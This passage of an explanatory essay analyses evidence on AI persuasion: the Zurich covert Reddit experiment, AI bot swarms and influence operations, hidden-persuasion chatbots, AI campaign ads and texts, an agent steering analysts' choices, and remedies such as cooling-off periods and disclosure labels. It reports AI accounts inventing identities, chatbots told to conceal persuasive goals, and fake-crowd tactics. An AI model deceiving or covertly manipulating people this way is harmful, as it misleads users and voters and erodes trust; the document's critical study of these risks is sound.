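The Zurich researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so and that the study would have been impossible if users had known. The moderators replied that they would have refused permission, and that OpenAI had tested persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the "values based arguments" in their approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the university's ethics commission again.

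The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the project gave important insights and posed minimal risk. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", as quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit made formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university told Research Live that they did so "of their own accord", as reported in *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

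According to the write-up, no user ever suggested that an AI had written the comments. However, Reddit had already removed most of the roughly 34 accounts for breaking its terms of service, so the moderators listed only 13 as still active.

### How much better than people?

The experiment randomly assigned posts to different versions of the AI, but it did not randomize whether an AI or a person replied. The human figure of 2.7% comes from everybody who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a quick sentence, while the AI submitted the best of 16 drafts every time. A fairer comparison would have paid skilled users to answer a random share of the same posts, much as Hackenburg and colleagues later paid champion debaters.

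The missing posts are another weakness. If posts whose authors never replied were more likely to disappear, leaving them out would have made the AI look more successful. But even if none of the 583 missing posts had produced a delta, the AI's average success rate would have fallen from about 15% to about 7%, still more than twice the human rate. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* also criticises the study for not controlling for bots and trolls. Some of the posters who awarded deltas may have been bots.

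It is also hard to tell how much persuasion a delta represents. In the write-up's example, a poster gives one to a commenter for raising factors he had ignored, but he may still think that physics teachers should earn more. Nobody asked posters how far their opinions had moved or contacted them a month later, so the 18% can't be compared with the percentage-point effects in the laboratory experiments. The forum also attracts people who want to hear the other side and rewards them for acknowledging it. Someone who is angry about a new bus lane and hasn't asked for other views might be much harder to persuade.

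The AI was therefore probably much better than the typical commenter at earning deltas, but its exact rank is doubtful. The researchers wrote that the personalised version was approaching thresholds that experts associate with existential risks from AI. A forum's reward system is weak evidence for that claim, particularly when the only account of the results is an extended abstract. Other researchers can't easily check the results because the released comments are not labelled by version.

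### Speed, numbers, tailoring or lies

Fast replies are unlikely to explain the AI accounts' success. The software waited at least ten minutes before replying, and the AI's lead remained when the researchers allowed for how soon after the post each comment appeared. A person writing at the pace of the debaters in the typing-speed experiment could have produced the typical 226-word comment in less than seven minutes.

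Thinking speed may have helped more. A debater would need nearly two hours to write 16 such comments, not counting the time to compare them or read the poster's last 100 messages. The write-up doesn't report how the rejected drafts would have done. In the experiments with 19 models, choosing among drafts added only 0.6 points for commercial models, so the tournament among drafts may not have mattered much here.

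The researchers made surprisingly little use of parallel reach. The 1,532 comments amount to about 13 comments and 2,900 words a day, which one full-time writer could produce. They were spread across 1,515 discussions, so the AI almost always commented only once in each, and it rarely held a conversation or used one account to support another. Having many accounts gave the AI more chances to earn a delta, but there is no sign that it made each comment more likely to earn one. It may have made the lies harder to detect, since users can look up an account's history and might have become suspicious if the same account had claimed to be both a trauma counsellor and a foreign patient.

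Having a researcher read each comment greatly limited how many posts the AI could answer, but it did not stop the AI from inventing victims.

Personalisation made no clear difference. The personalised version did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic one, but if the groups were about equal in size, the interval around that gap runs from roughly −7 to 10. This is consistent with the small gains from personalisation in the 19-model experiments. The version trained on successful comments did about half as well as the other two, but the training may not be the reason, because this version used only GPT-4o, while the others also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

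The largest unknown is how much lying helped the AI persuade people. Nobody has published a comparison of how many deltas it earned with and without an invented identity. Such a comparison would be imperfect, because the AI chose when to invent an identity and may have done so on topics where people were easier to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that relied on stories and empathy without evidence had about a third of the usual effect, which suggests that ordinary arguments could explain much of the AI's persuasiveness on Reddit too.

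Personal testimony can still be a good reason to change one's mind. Suppose a man believes that all burglary victims want long sentences, and a commenter replies that she was burgled twice and didn't want either burglar sent to prison. He should reconsider, unless the commenter was made up. Making her up would be manipulation even on a narrow definition, and more time to think would not expose it, as with the letting agent's invented viewers.

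### Manufactured agreement

Many accounts could agree with one another, which a single persuader cannot do. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Jonas Kunst, who helped lead the work, told Live Science that people tend to see some value in what most others believe (*Next-generation AI 'swarms' will invade social media by mimicking human behavior*).

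Trusting a view more when many people hold it is often sensible. If nine people judge a question independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If one operator writes all nine opinions, they carry no more information than one, but a reader who thinks they came from nine people will give them far too much weight. Every comment could be polite and accurate, and the reader would still have a false belief about how many people hold the view.

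Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to improve through rapid testing. An operator shows two versions of a message to similar groups of people, keeps the one that does better and repeats the process. They suggest a swarm might run millions of such tests and spread the winning versions "at machine speed".

The software would still have to wait for people to respond. An operator would need about 45,000 posts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 17% and 18%. At the Zurich team's pace of about 13 posts a day, that would take nearly ten years. Detecting a difference between 12% and 18% would take only about 1,100 posts, or 12 weeks. Using more accounts on more forums could partly offset the wait. Likes arrive faster than deltas, but they are a weaker sign of persuasion because thousands can come from people who already agreed with the message.

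The Zurich experiment tested neither idea, because its accounts worked separately and its methods did not adapt to each day's results. An earlier network came closer to the fake crowd. In Salon's *Swarms of AI bots are threatening democracy* (2026), one of the researchers who warned about swarms describes finding more than a thousand AI bots on Twitter in 2023. The bots promoted cryptocurrency scams. They also held realistic discussions with one another and with people, and these discussions led the site's algorithm to show their posts more widely. The researchers found the bots only because some posts contained ChatGPT's refusals to write what the operators wanted.

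Meta and US officials have since reported seeing several parts of the predicted swarm. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes automated accounts that used AI to write relevant comments under a network's main posts, and fake people with matching AI-generated photos, videos and biographies. US officials said AI agents had opened fake accounts and coordinated their messages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse*.

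The rest is still mostly a forecast. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and AI to come first. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) considers it unsettled whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns change public opinion at all.

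Covert AI accounts can do damage even if they persuade nobody. After the Reddit experiment became public, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if users no longer trusted that they were talking to people. One Retraction Watch reader wrote of becoming "unpersuadable" if such accounts became common. That would protect the reader from made-up testimony, but the reader would also disregard people describing their real experiences.

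## An eight-week field test and the 2026 US elections

The people who argued with the Zurich accounts had gone to the forum to have their opinions challenged. Most people open a chatbot for other reasons, such as fixing a spreadsheet, so anyone using it to sway them would have to slip in arguments along the way. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a custom-built chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them.

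| | Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | Extra people per 100 on the chatbot's side of a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

Standard deviations let readers compare questions that use different scales. On a 0 to 100 scale where answers have a standard deviation of 25, the two shifts would be 0.85 and 9 points. Nine points is close to what chatbots achieved in the laboratory, so these participants were not unusually hard to persuade.

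The hidden chatbot's effect may have been zero. If the three groups were equal in size and the analysis didn't adjust for people's initial views, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.12. The top of that range is only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

The average effect could be small because the policy rarely came up. If a hidden argument worked as well as an open conversation, only about 9% of people (0.034 ÷ 0.36) would have needed to hear one to produce this result. The effect could also be small because most people heard several arguments and hardly any changed their minds. The second explanation would be more reassuring, because under the first, people who discuss politics with a chatbot every day might still be swayed.

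The timing favoured the open conversation, because it came last and its effect had less time to wear off. In the experiments with 19 models, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations, four times that of the hidden arguments.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because researchers assign participants to a persuasive conversation and a chatbot can't force its users into one. Kalla also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The two results are compatible, since a chatbot can be very persuasive in a conversation that its users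 seldom choose to have.

The chatbots that promoted sponsored books also had a hidden goal, and they succeeded far more often. But their users had come to choose a book, so every conversation was already about books. Kalla's chatbot had to wait for users to bring up the policy, and answering faster would not have made them do so more often. A pushier chatbot could bring it up first, though users might notice or switch to another product.

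### Advertisements made with AI

Three weeks before Kalla posted these results, the United States held midterm elections in which campaigns used AI heavily for the first time. The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, identified close to 300 ads made with AI. Campaigns spent over $187 million on them, up from about $50,000 in 2024, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* the midterms.

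The AI advertisements still made up less than 3% of spending on all advertisements, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). The true share may be higher, because missing disclaimers made AI advertisements hard to find. The project's researchers describe this problem in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), and say they relied on news coverage, student coders and a tracking firm. More than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclaimer, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

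More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Michigan, the Republican Mike Rogers ran an advertisement showing his opponent, Abdul El-Sayed, hiding in a Trojan horse with other left-wing politicians, and El-Sayed won. Basil Smikle, a Democratic strategist, said in NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that such advertisements were quick and possibly cheap to make. He said they were not necessarily pivotal, partly because many were absurd. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist, remembered none of them but thought they helped reinforce a campaign's message.

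These are strategists' impressions, and the strategists describe no comparison between voters who saw the advertisements and similar voters who did not. A losing candidate might have lost by more without the advertisements. In Texas, the Republican Ken Paxton used AI advertisements and lost to the Democrat James Talarico, but he had won his primary earlier in the year with the help of one that showed his rival dancing with a Democrat.

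The advertisements are also poor evidence about the kind of AI that did well in the laboratory. That AI answered people's objections with dozens of facts, whereas a video of a Trojan horse is the same for every viewer. AI's speed helped campaigns produce the videos, but it didn't change the pace at which voters watched them.

### Texts that most people ignore

A few campaigns came closer to the laboratory experiments by having chatbots text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, sent 23,000 texts. About 400 people, or 1.7%, had a conversation with the chatbot. Vector Political, a Democratic firm, sent over 3 million texts, and about 35,000 of them, or 1.2%, led to conversations.

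If Parsi's 400 conversations had worked as well as the open conversation in Kalla's experiment and won over 21 people in every hundred, he would have gained 84 supporters from 23,000 texts. This estimate is generous, because some of the people who replied probably supported him already and some of the effect would have faded before the election.

Vector says 10% to 20% of people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour, which would be one or two people for every thousand texts sent. An hour of texting may include long gaps, but it is much longer than the conversations in the experiments. One woman, who knew she was writing to a "digital assistant", told Vector's chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before.

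CBS News does not report the reply rate for similar texts from human volunteers, so readers cannot tell whether voters were avoiding AI or just ignoring another campaign text. It also does not report how many people changed their minds. Campaigns used the chatbots partly to find out what voters thought. One vendor's system scored each person's support from 0 to 100, and Parsi himself telephoned many of those who disagreed with him.

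The software's main attraction was that it can hold many conversations at once, adding up to thousands a day. Vector had a second bot check each answer before sending it, which slowed responses somewhat. Vendors also limited the chatbots to material the campaign had approved, so the chatbots may have had fewer facts to offer than the models in the experiments.

### What the polls can and cannot show

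In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looks for an effect in the election results. He reasons that if AI advertisements had changed minds, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans, who paid for most of them. The polls would have partly missed this swing, so Republicans should have done better than their polls. They did worse, and he concludes that AI persuasion was probably not what moved voters.

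He is right about the direction of the error. Polls understated the Democrats' margin by about 4 percentage points on average across 27 races for governor and senator, according to Pew Research Center's *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (2026). But polling errors have many causes, and most of this one seems to have had little to do with people changing their minds.

Strength In Numbers' *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (2026) traces most of the error to turnout. The 2026 electorate had voted for Kamala Harris by about 5 points in 2024, while the country had voted for Donald Trump by 1.5, so turnout moved the electorate about 6.5 points toward the Democrats. The newsletter's model had predicted a shift of 3 points, which left 3.5 points of Democratic margin unaccounted for. In 25 comparisons where adjusting for likely voters made a poll more Republican,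 the adjusted figure missed the result by 4.4 points and the unadjusted one by 2.6.

The same analysis includes direct data on people who switched parties. In the newsletter's final poll, 9% of Trump's 2024 voters who said they would definitely vote planned to back a Democrat for the House. In a survey of people who actually voted, the figure was 7%. The gap is within the margin of error, but if it is real, a few Trump voters returned to the Republicans at the end. Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion would have caused this kind of movement.

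His test could also have missed any persuasion that happened early. Researchers had counted $137 million of the $187 million by 21 October, nearly two weeks before the election. If those advertisements had won voters over by then, the last polls would have reflected the change, so it would not have appeared as an error.

The polling errors in individual states don't settle the question either. Talking Points Memo's *How Much Did Polls Underestimate Democrats?* compares polls with results in 12 Senate races. Polls understated the Democrats by 9 points in Texas and by 3 in Michigan, both of which had well-known AI advertisements. The advertisements may have angered Texans into voting for Talarico, but the polls were also 9 points out in Georgia and North Carolina. A useful comparison would need each state's spending on AI advertisements, and would have to allow for campaigns spending more where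 they expected a close race.

The polls therefore make it unlikely that AI advertisements caused a large late swing. They can't rule out an effect of a point or two, about the size Barnes found for older propaganda, because a four-point error in the other direction could easily hide it.

### Covert campaigns from abroad

Governments that run covert campaigns can lie more freely than candidates, and voters can't punish them for it. Tadepalli cites the first report on such operations from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. OpenAI rated five operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread, and none scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

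That report dates from 2024, and models have improved greatly since then, but the 2026 operations that CNA describes do not seem to have been much more successful. The analysis firm Graphika found that three groups of China-linked accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles. In October, OpenAI reported on an operation linked to Iran that had published about 100 articles under false names since July 2025, or about seven a month, which one human writer could produce.

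The Russian operation Doppelgänger worked on a much larger scale than the Zurich researchers did. According to the security firm Alethea, it used more than 50 fake accounts, over 150,000 posts and more than 1,000 bots to target American, Israeli and French elections at the same time. The number of posts does not show how many people read or believed them.

Tadepalli also mentions that the Midas Project, an organisation that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chip maker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. He doubts that such posts persuaded anybody, though this is his impression from what he sees online.

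Threat reports are biased because they cover only the operations that somebody caught. A campaign with convincing accounts and an unsuspecting audience would be less likely to appear in one. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told CNA that companies or officials may have quietly stopped some attempts and that others may come to light much later. The election teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta may also have caused some of the failures, in which case those failures reflect the teams' work more than how persuasive the AI was.

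These reports mostly measure how many people an operation reached, which does not establish whether it influenced any of them. They do show that producing text quickly and cheaply has not guaranteed an audience.

### Getting people to listen

Several writers think this explains why AI persuades people well in experiments but poorly elsewhere. Chen, Kalla and Le (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Laboratory studies mostly measure the second step. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, also note that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure".

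The average effect of a campaign is roughly

share of people who listen × effect on those who do

Suppose the town in the earlier example texts 10,000 residents about opening its library on Sundays. If 2% reply and the conversation moves them by 9 points, the average shift across all 10,000 is 0.18 points. A much more persuasive AI that moved them by 18 points would raise the average to only 0.36. The town could get the same result with its existing AI by getting 4% of residents to reply.

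Simon (2026) argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that persuasiveness is the easy part, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs between $48 and $75 with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The chatbot costs very little to run, but the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, so the total saving is far smaller than the saving on labour.

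Tadepalli adds that participants in experiments sign up to give the AI their attention and tend to treat it as a trustworthy source, whereas a canvasser has to get people's attention at the door. He also suspects that people who volunteer for such studies don't hold their beliefs very strongly. This is less certain, since the AI also shifted the views of many people who were initially opposed. David Rand, who worked on several of the laboratory studies, agrees that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them, which AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes as a high bar.

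Speed does little to get people to start a conversation. A chatbot that thinks a hundred times faster can prepare a better answer, but only after somebody writes to it. A campaign can also use AI to text more people at once, but if every campaign does this, each text will probably get less attention.

Software could still help find a better opening line. With a reply rate of 1.2%, a campaign would need to send about 3,800 texts to have an 80% chance of detecting a message that doubled the reply rate, and about 390,000 to have the same chance of detecting one that raised it to 1.3%. Vector sent over 3 million texts. But human campaigners can run the same tests, and even if the reply rate doubled, almost 98% of people would not reply.

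Linch, writing for the research organisation Forethought, defines persuasion broadly, to include capturing attention and building relationships. By that definition, a low reply rate is partly a failure of skill, which future systems might overcome.

### Unused ability

Current AI systems may already be more persuasive than experiments or campaigns suggest. Linch compares two tests of OpenAI's GPT-4o on arguments for r/ChangeMyView. Raters paid by OpenAI placed the model's written arguments at about the 78th percentile of human users. In the covert Zurich experiment, AI accounts reached about the 98th percentile.

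The comparison is suggestive, but one test asked for ratings while the other counted deltas. The Zurich accounts also used other models, chose from 16 drafts and invented life stories. Linch argues more broadly that experiments may underestimate what a determined manipulator could do, because researchers face ethical limits that the manipulator would ignore.

Katie Harbath, a political technology consultant, told CBS News that campaigns were "still very much in the experimental stage" with AI. Spending on AI advertisements rose from almost nothing to $187 million in two years, so the 2026 midterms may be a poor guide to 2028. Steinhauser expects the next advertisements to target individuals based on their online behaviour, although tailoring added little in the experiments with 19 models.

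Even so, unused ability matters most where people are already listening. A better argument will not help with a text that nobody opens.

### Chatbots that people already consult

A chatbot that someone uses every day doesn't have to compete for their attention. Survey estimates of the share of American adults who have used AI for election information range from 8% to 40%, according to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). About 65% of adults say they at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results.

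Researchers at Princeton had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same election questions in their own accounts, twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Two other AI models rated the slant of each answer. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The chatbot told users how to vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, but it changed what it emphasised.

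The slant is tiny and mostly confirms what people already think. But it shows that a chatbot can shift its answers in ways users would struggle to notice, since each user sees only their own version.

Campaigns have begun trying to influence these answers. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a transit board race near Denver that chatbots did not recognise. One candidate posted his profile on Ballotpedia, an election information website, and got his opponents to do the same. Voters were better informed as a result. A dishonest campaign could plant false claims in the same kinds of sources, and voters might believe those claims because they had asked the question themselves.

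Kalla's experiment is the best available test of whether regular use makes people easy to influence, and it found very little evidence that it does. But it lasted eight weeks and used a general assistant, whereas the bond Barnes imagined between a person and an AI companion might take months to form. People might also talk to a companion about politics more often, or be less willing to disagree with it. Finally, Kalla tried to change views that people already held, and someone who asks a trusted chatbot about an unfamiliar question doesn't have one yet.

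### Professionals who have to read the answer

Some people can't ignore an AI because reading its work is their job. A manipulator who wanted to change a single budget or safety decision would need the attention of a few officials, who might be using an AI agent to do the analysis.

Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* reports that researchers at Anthropic tested this with 50 professional analysts. The analysts used the company's Claude Code agent to judge whether an invented farming cooperative should extend an advisory programme to all its members. They had to make four choices about method, such as how to measure productivity, each with two defensible options. Without telling the analysts, the researchers flipped a coin to decide which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue for that option without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence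 favoured the other one.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence from the agent, they would have matched its coin-flip choice about half the time, so it seems to have decided roughly 72% of the choices (0.86 − 0.14). Analysts who already had a view changed their minds in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, compared with only 6% when it agreed.

Many participants did not recognise how much the agent had influenced them. Although 77% used the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes word for word, only 15% said so. Just over half thought the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it had influenced the others.

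The agent had less influence over the recommendation itself. 54% of analysts recommended extending the programme when the agent favoured it, compared with 36% when the agent opposed it. With only 50 people, that difference could be due to chance. By the time they made their recommendation, the analysts had calculated results and a threshold to compare them with, although the agent's earlier advice may have affected those calculations.

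This setting favoured influence. Both options were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by accepting the agent's suggestion, and the researchers had deliberately made the agents more opinionated than usual. People might resist more if the agent recommended something clearly wrong. But these analysts had to engage with the agent to finish their work, so the experiment avoided the lack of engagement that made the campaign texts fail.

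The researchers did not vary the agent's speed. Speed could matter more here than in an election, because an analyst who receives a finished analysis in minutes might need days to repeat it by another method. If her manager expects an answer that afternoon, she may have time to check the arithmetic but not to find out how the other option would have turned out.

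## Rules and safeguards for the slower side

An analyst who receives a finished study in minutes and must answer by the afternoon would be safer with another week. Consumer law has given hurried buyers a few extra days since the 1960s, so there is some evidence of how much extra time helps.

### Time to cancel

A cooling-off period is a number of days after a sale during which the buyer may cancel without giving a reason. Lawmakers designed it mainly for door-to-door selling. *Doorstep Selling*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, explains that a buyer surprised at home by a salesman can't compare prices, and may sign as a favour or just to get rid of him.

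A US Federal Trade Commission rule lets buyers cancel until midnight on the third business day after a sale at their home or workplace, or at a temporary site such as a hotel room. The rule does not cover sales made entirely online, by post or by phone, so someone persuaded by a chatbot to buy a mattress on a website can't use it to cancel, though the shop may accept returns.

European Union (EU) law also covers online sales and gives buyers 14 days to withdraw. The UK Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' impact assessment, *EU Consumer Rights Directive* (2012), explains that the period starts when the goods arrive or, for a service, when the buyer signs the contract. If the seller doesn't mention the right to withdraw, it lasts for about a year. Since 19 June 2026, websites and apps that sell something must also make it easy to withdraw from the purchase there, according to ECC-Net's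 *New law makes it easier to cancel online purchases* (2026).

The exceptions matter for people who send AI agents to shop. A hotel room for fixed dates is exempt, so an agent that books the wrong one may leave its owner with no legal way to cancel. Goods whose price follows the financial markets are also exempt. That exception makes sense, because a buyer with two weeks to cancel would do so whenever the price fell, and the seller would be stuck with a stale price like the ferry dealer's.

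Few people use these rights. For *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Sovern surveyed American businesses in 2010 and collected older studies. Consumer Affairs Victoria's *Cooling-off periods in Victoria* (2009) reports an Australian survey, and the British assessment gives figures from direct-selling firms.

| People or firms surveyed | What they reported |
|---|---|
| More than 1,400 US consumers, 1981 | Nobody had cancelled under the rule |
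| 100 US direct-selling executives, 1981 | Buyers cancelled 0.3% of contracts within three days |
| 155 US businesses, mostly home improvement contractors, 2010 | 35% said buyers never cancel, and 29% said fewer than 1% do |
| UK direct-selling firms, by 2012 | Buyers cancelled 4.6% of orders |
| 1,500 consumers in Victoria, by 2009 | 8% had cancelled something in the past two years |

The Australian figure counts people, while most of the others count sales, so it differs from them less than it appears to. The 2010 American survey is also unreliable, because only about one in ten of the businesses called agreed to take part, and they answered from memory.

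A right that buyers rarely use may still be effective if most of them are satisfied. Of the consumers surveyed in 1981 who had bought something covered by the rule, only 28 said they were less than very satisfied. But about 82% had not received their goods when the three days ended, so many could not yet judge what they had bought. The European rule avoids this problem by starting the period at delivery.

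Sovern found that it helps to tell buyers out loud about their right to cancel. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53% said that nobody ever cancelled, compared with 27% of those who also mentioned the right in person. One seller who did not mention it explained that doing so might "induce a cancellation". The sellers chose whether to mention it, so those who did may have differed in other ways. A chatbot could easily be required to mention the right at the end of every sale.

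Adding more days seems to do less. The British firms in the table already allowed 14 days, and only 10% to 20% of cancellations came in the second week, which is at most one order in a hundred. The UK's Office of Fair Trading (OFT, 2012) reported that stronger cancellation rights had led buyers to cancel an extra £8.5 million of doorstep purchases a year, or about 0.2% of a £4.7 billion market. High-pressure tactics persisted, including discounts for anyone who signed on the day, and sellers have little reason to stop hurrying buyers if so few of them cancel.

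When the European Commission evaluated the directive in 2017, consumers, their associations and national authorities rated the right of withdrawal among its most effective provisions. These ratings reflect opinion, though, and a right that makes people feel safe may also make them more willing to sign. The OFT estimated that added confidence had raised doorstep sales by £57 million a year, nearly seven times the value of the extra cancellations.

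Cooling-off periods give buyers more time, which mostly offsets a seller's ability to reply quickly and make many claims in a short time. If a chatbot makes forty claims and closes a sale in two minutes, the buyer still has two weeks to check those claims. Cooling-off periods don't limit how many people the software can talk to at once. If it persuades a million people to buy and 95% of them keep what they bought, the seller still has 950,000 sales.

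Sellers can also use the cooling-off period. The psychologist Robert Cialdini found that sales organisations responded to cooling-off laws by having customers fill in the agreement themselves, because people are less likely to go back on something they have written. A chatbot could ask a customer to type out her reasons for buying, then write to her every evening until the cancellation deadline.

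The remedy also works only when there is a contract to cancel. It doesn't help a voter who learns a week after the election that a chatbot misled her, because she can't withdraw her ballot.

### Shorter or slower answers

When an AI had to write at a debater's pace and length, it lost about 30% of its effect on opinion. A law could in principle impose similar limits on every chatbot that tries to persuade people, as Kobi Hackenburg has suggested.

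A law limiting how much and how quickly a chatbot can write when trying to persuade someone would be hard to draft. If it limited only the length of each message, the chatbot could send five in a row, so the limit would have to cover a period of time or a whole conversation. The law would also have to exempt other uses, since someone who wants a spreadsheet fixed would gain nothing from 50-word replies sent 90 seconds apart. It would be easy to apply to a campaign's own chatbot, whose purpose is clear. Applying it to a general assistant that occasionally slips in an argument would be much harder, because a regulator would have to read the conversations to find the relevant ones. People who run a model on their own computers could ignore the limit.

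The limits also removed about two-thirds of the AI's fact-checkable claims while reducing persuasion by less than a third. That is a good tradeoff when the claims are false or misleading, but a tenant who asks whether an eviction notice is valid may need every claim, including the exception that applies to her.

A delay without a word limit would take up the user's time but withhold no information. But nobody has tested whether a delay alone makes an AI less persuasive, so this least burdensome version of the policy might also be useless. A word limit might do little in some cases too, since the AI that argued against conspiracy theories lost little or none of its effect when it was brief.

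A word limit restricts how much an AI can say, and a mandatory delay makes it reply later, but neither slows its thinking. An AI that must wait 90 seconds before replying can use the time to write several drafts and choose the best. Exchanges have a simpler task when they pause trading or match orders in batches, because a market order has no content that a delay or limit could remove.

### Labels and warnings

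Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required chatbot providers to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. In the week before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* tested how much such a notice protects people.

In the experiment, 1,500 British adults chatted for two to six turns with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. A second group saw a prominent card before the conversation saying that the content was AI-generated, and a banner throughout. The third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which named the position it would defend and told it to persuade with facts and to conceal that goal. The chatbot had no information about what each participant had seen.

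Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the group without a label and by 13.1 points in the group with one. The label probably changed the increase by less than about two points in either direction. Support rose by only 6.3 points when the instructions were displayed. After statistical adjustment, this fuller disclosure reduced the increase by 6.8 points compared with the plain label (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3).

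The plain label gave people almost no new information. In every group, 98% or 99% said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, and nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Labels may have more effect where people can't tell that they are talking to an AI, as on Reddit, where the Zurich accounts passed for trauma counsellors and patients.

The fuller disclosure roughly halved the effect without removing any facts from the conversation. This compares well with limits on length and pace, though the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and issues. People who saw the disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the group without a label, spent longer in the chat and reported thinking of more objections. It seems to have led them to make better use of time they already had, which could help a reader facing high throughput, even though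 the disclosure does not slow anything down. However, they reported their objections after answering the opinion question, so some may have been explaining a view they had already settled on.

It is unclear which part of the disclosure worked. People learned the chatbot's goal, its methods and that it had been instructed to hide both, and that instruction alone would make many people wary. An honest campaign would have no such instruction to disclose, so its chatbot might lose less influence. Because a dishonest campaign could publish a false purpose, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recommends that such disclosures be binding and open to audit. Campaigns would have some reason to resist, since people who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stiffer penalties for it.

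A warning can also work without naming anyone's purpose. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a few sentences before they talked to an AI. These warned that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone may have prompted the models to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side.

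Two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total tested whether a warning reduced an AI's persuasive effect. In the first, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, and the warning reduced its effect by 1.8 points (interval 0.7 to 2.9). The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice of which of two organisations should get $100. In the second, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, and the warning reduced its effect by 3.2 points (interval just below zero to 6.5). For another group in the second experiment, who were also told which side the AI would take, the reduction was 3.5 points, so the extra detail made no clear difference.

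Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with an interval from 37% to 60%. That figure averages percentage reductions. When they averaged the reductions in points instead, the result was 2.1 points, a quarter of the 8.4 points by which opinions moved without a warning. The two results differ because the AI moved people much further on some topics than on others, and a small reduction is a large percentage of a small shift. The 48% estimate is therefore less certain than its interval suggests.

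People's general trust in AI fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, which could be chance. So the warning did not protect people by making them distrust AI altogether. But neither experiment tested whether the warning made people better at telling good claims from bad ones. If they discounted everything the AI said by the same amount, the warning weakened honest persuasion as much as dishonest persuasion. A public health service's truthful chatbot would then persuade fewer people.

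Warnings may also become less effective with repetition. These participants read theirs once, minutes before a single conversation, but someone who sees the same banner every day will probably stop noticing it. The result may not apply to shopping either, since in the ebook experiment a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no clear difference to how many readers chose a promoted book.

### The European ban on manipulation

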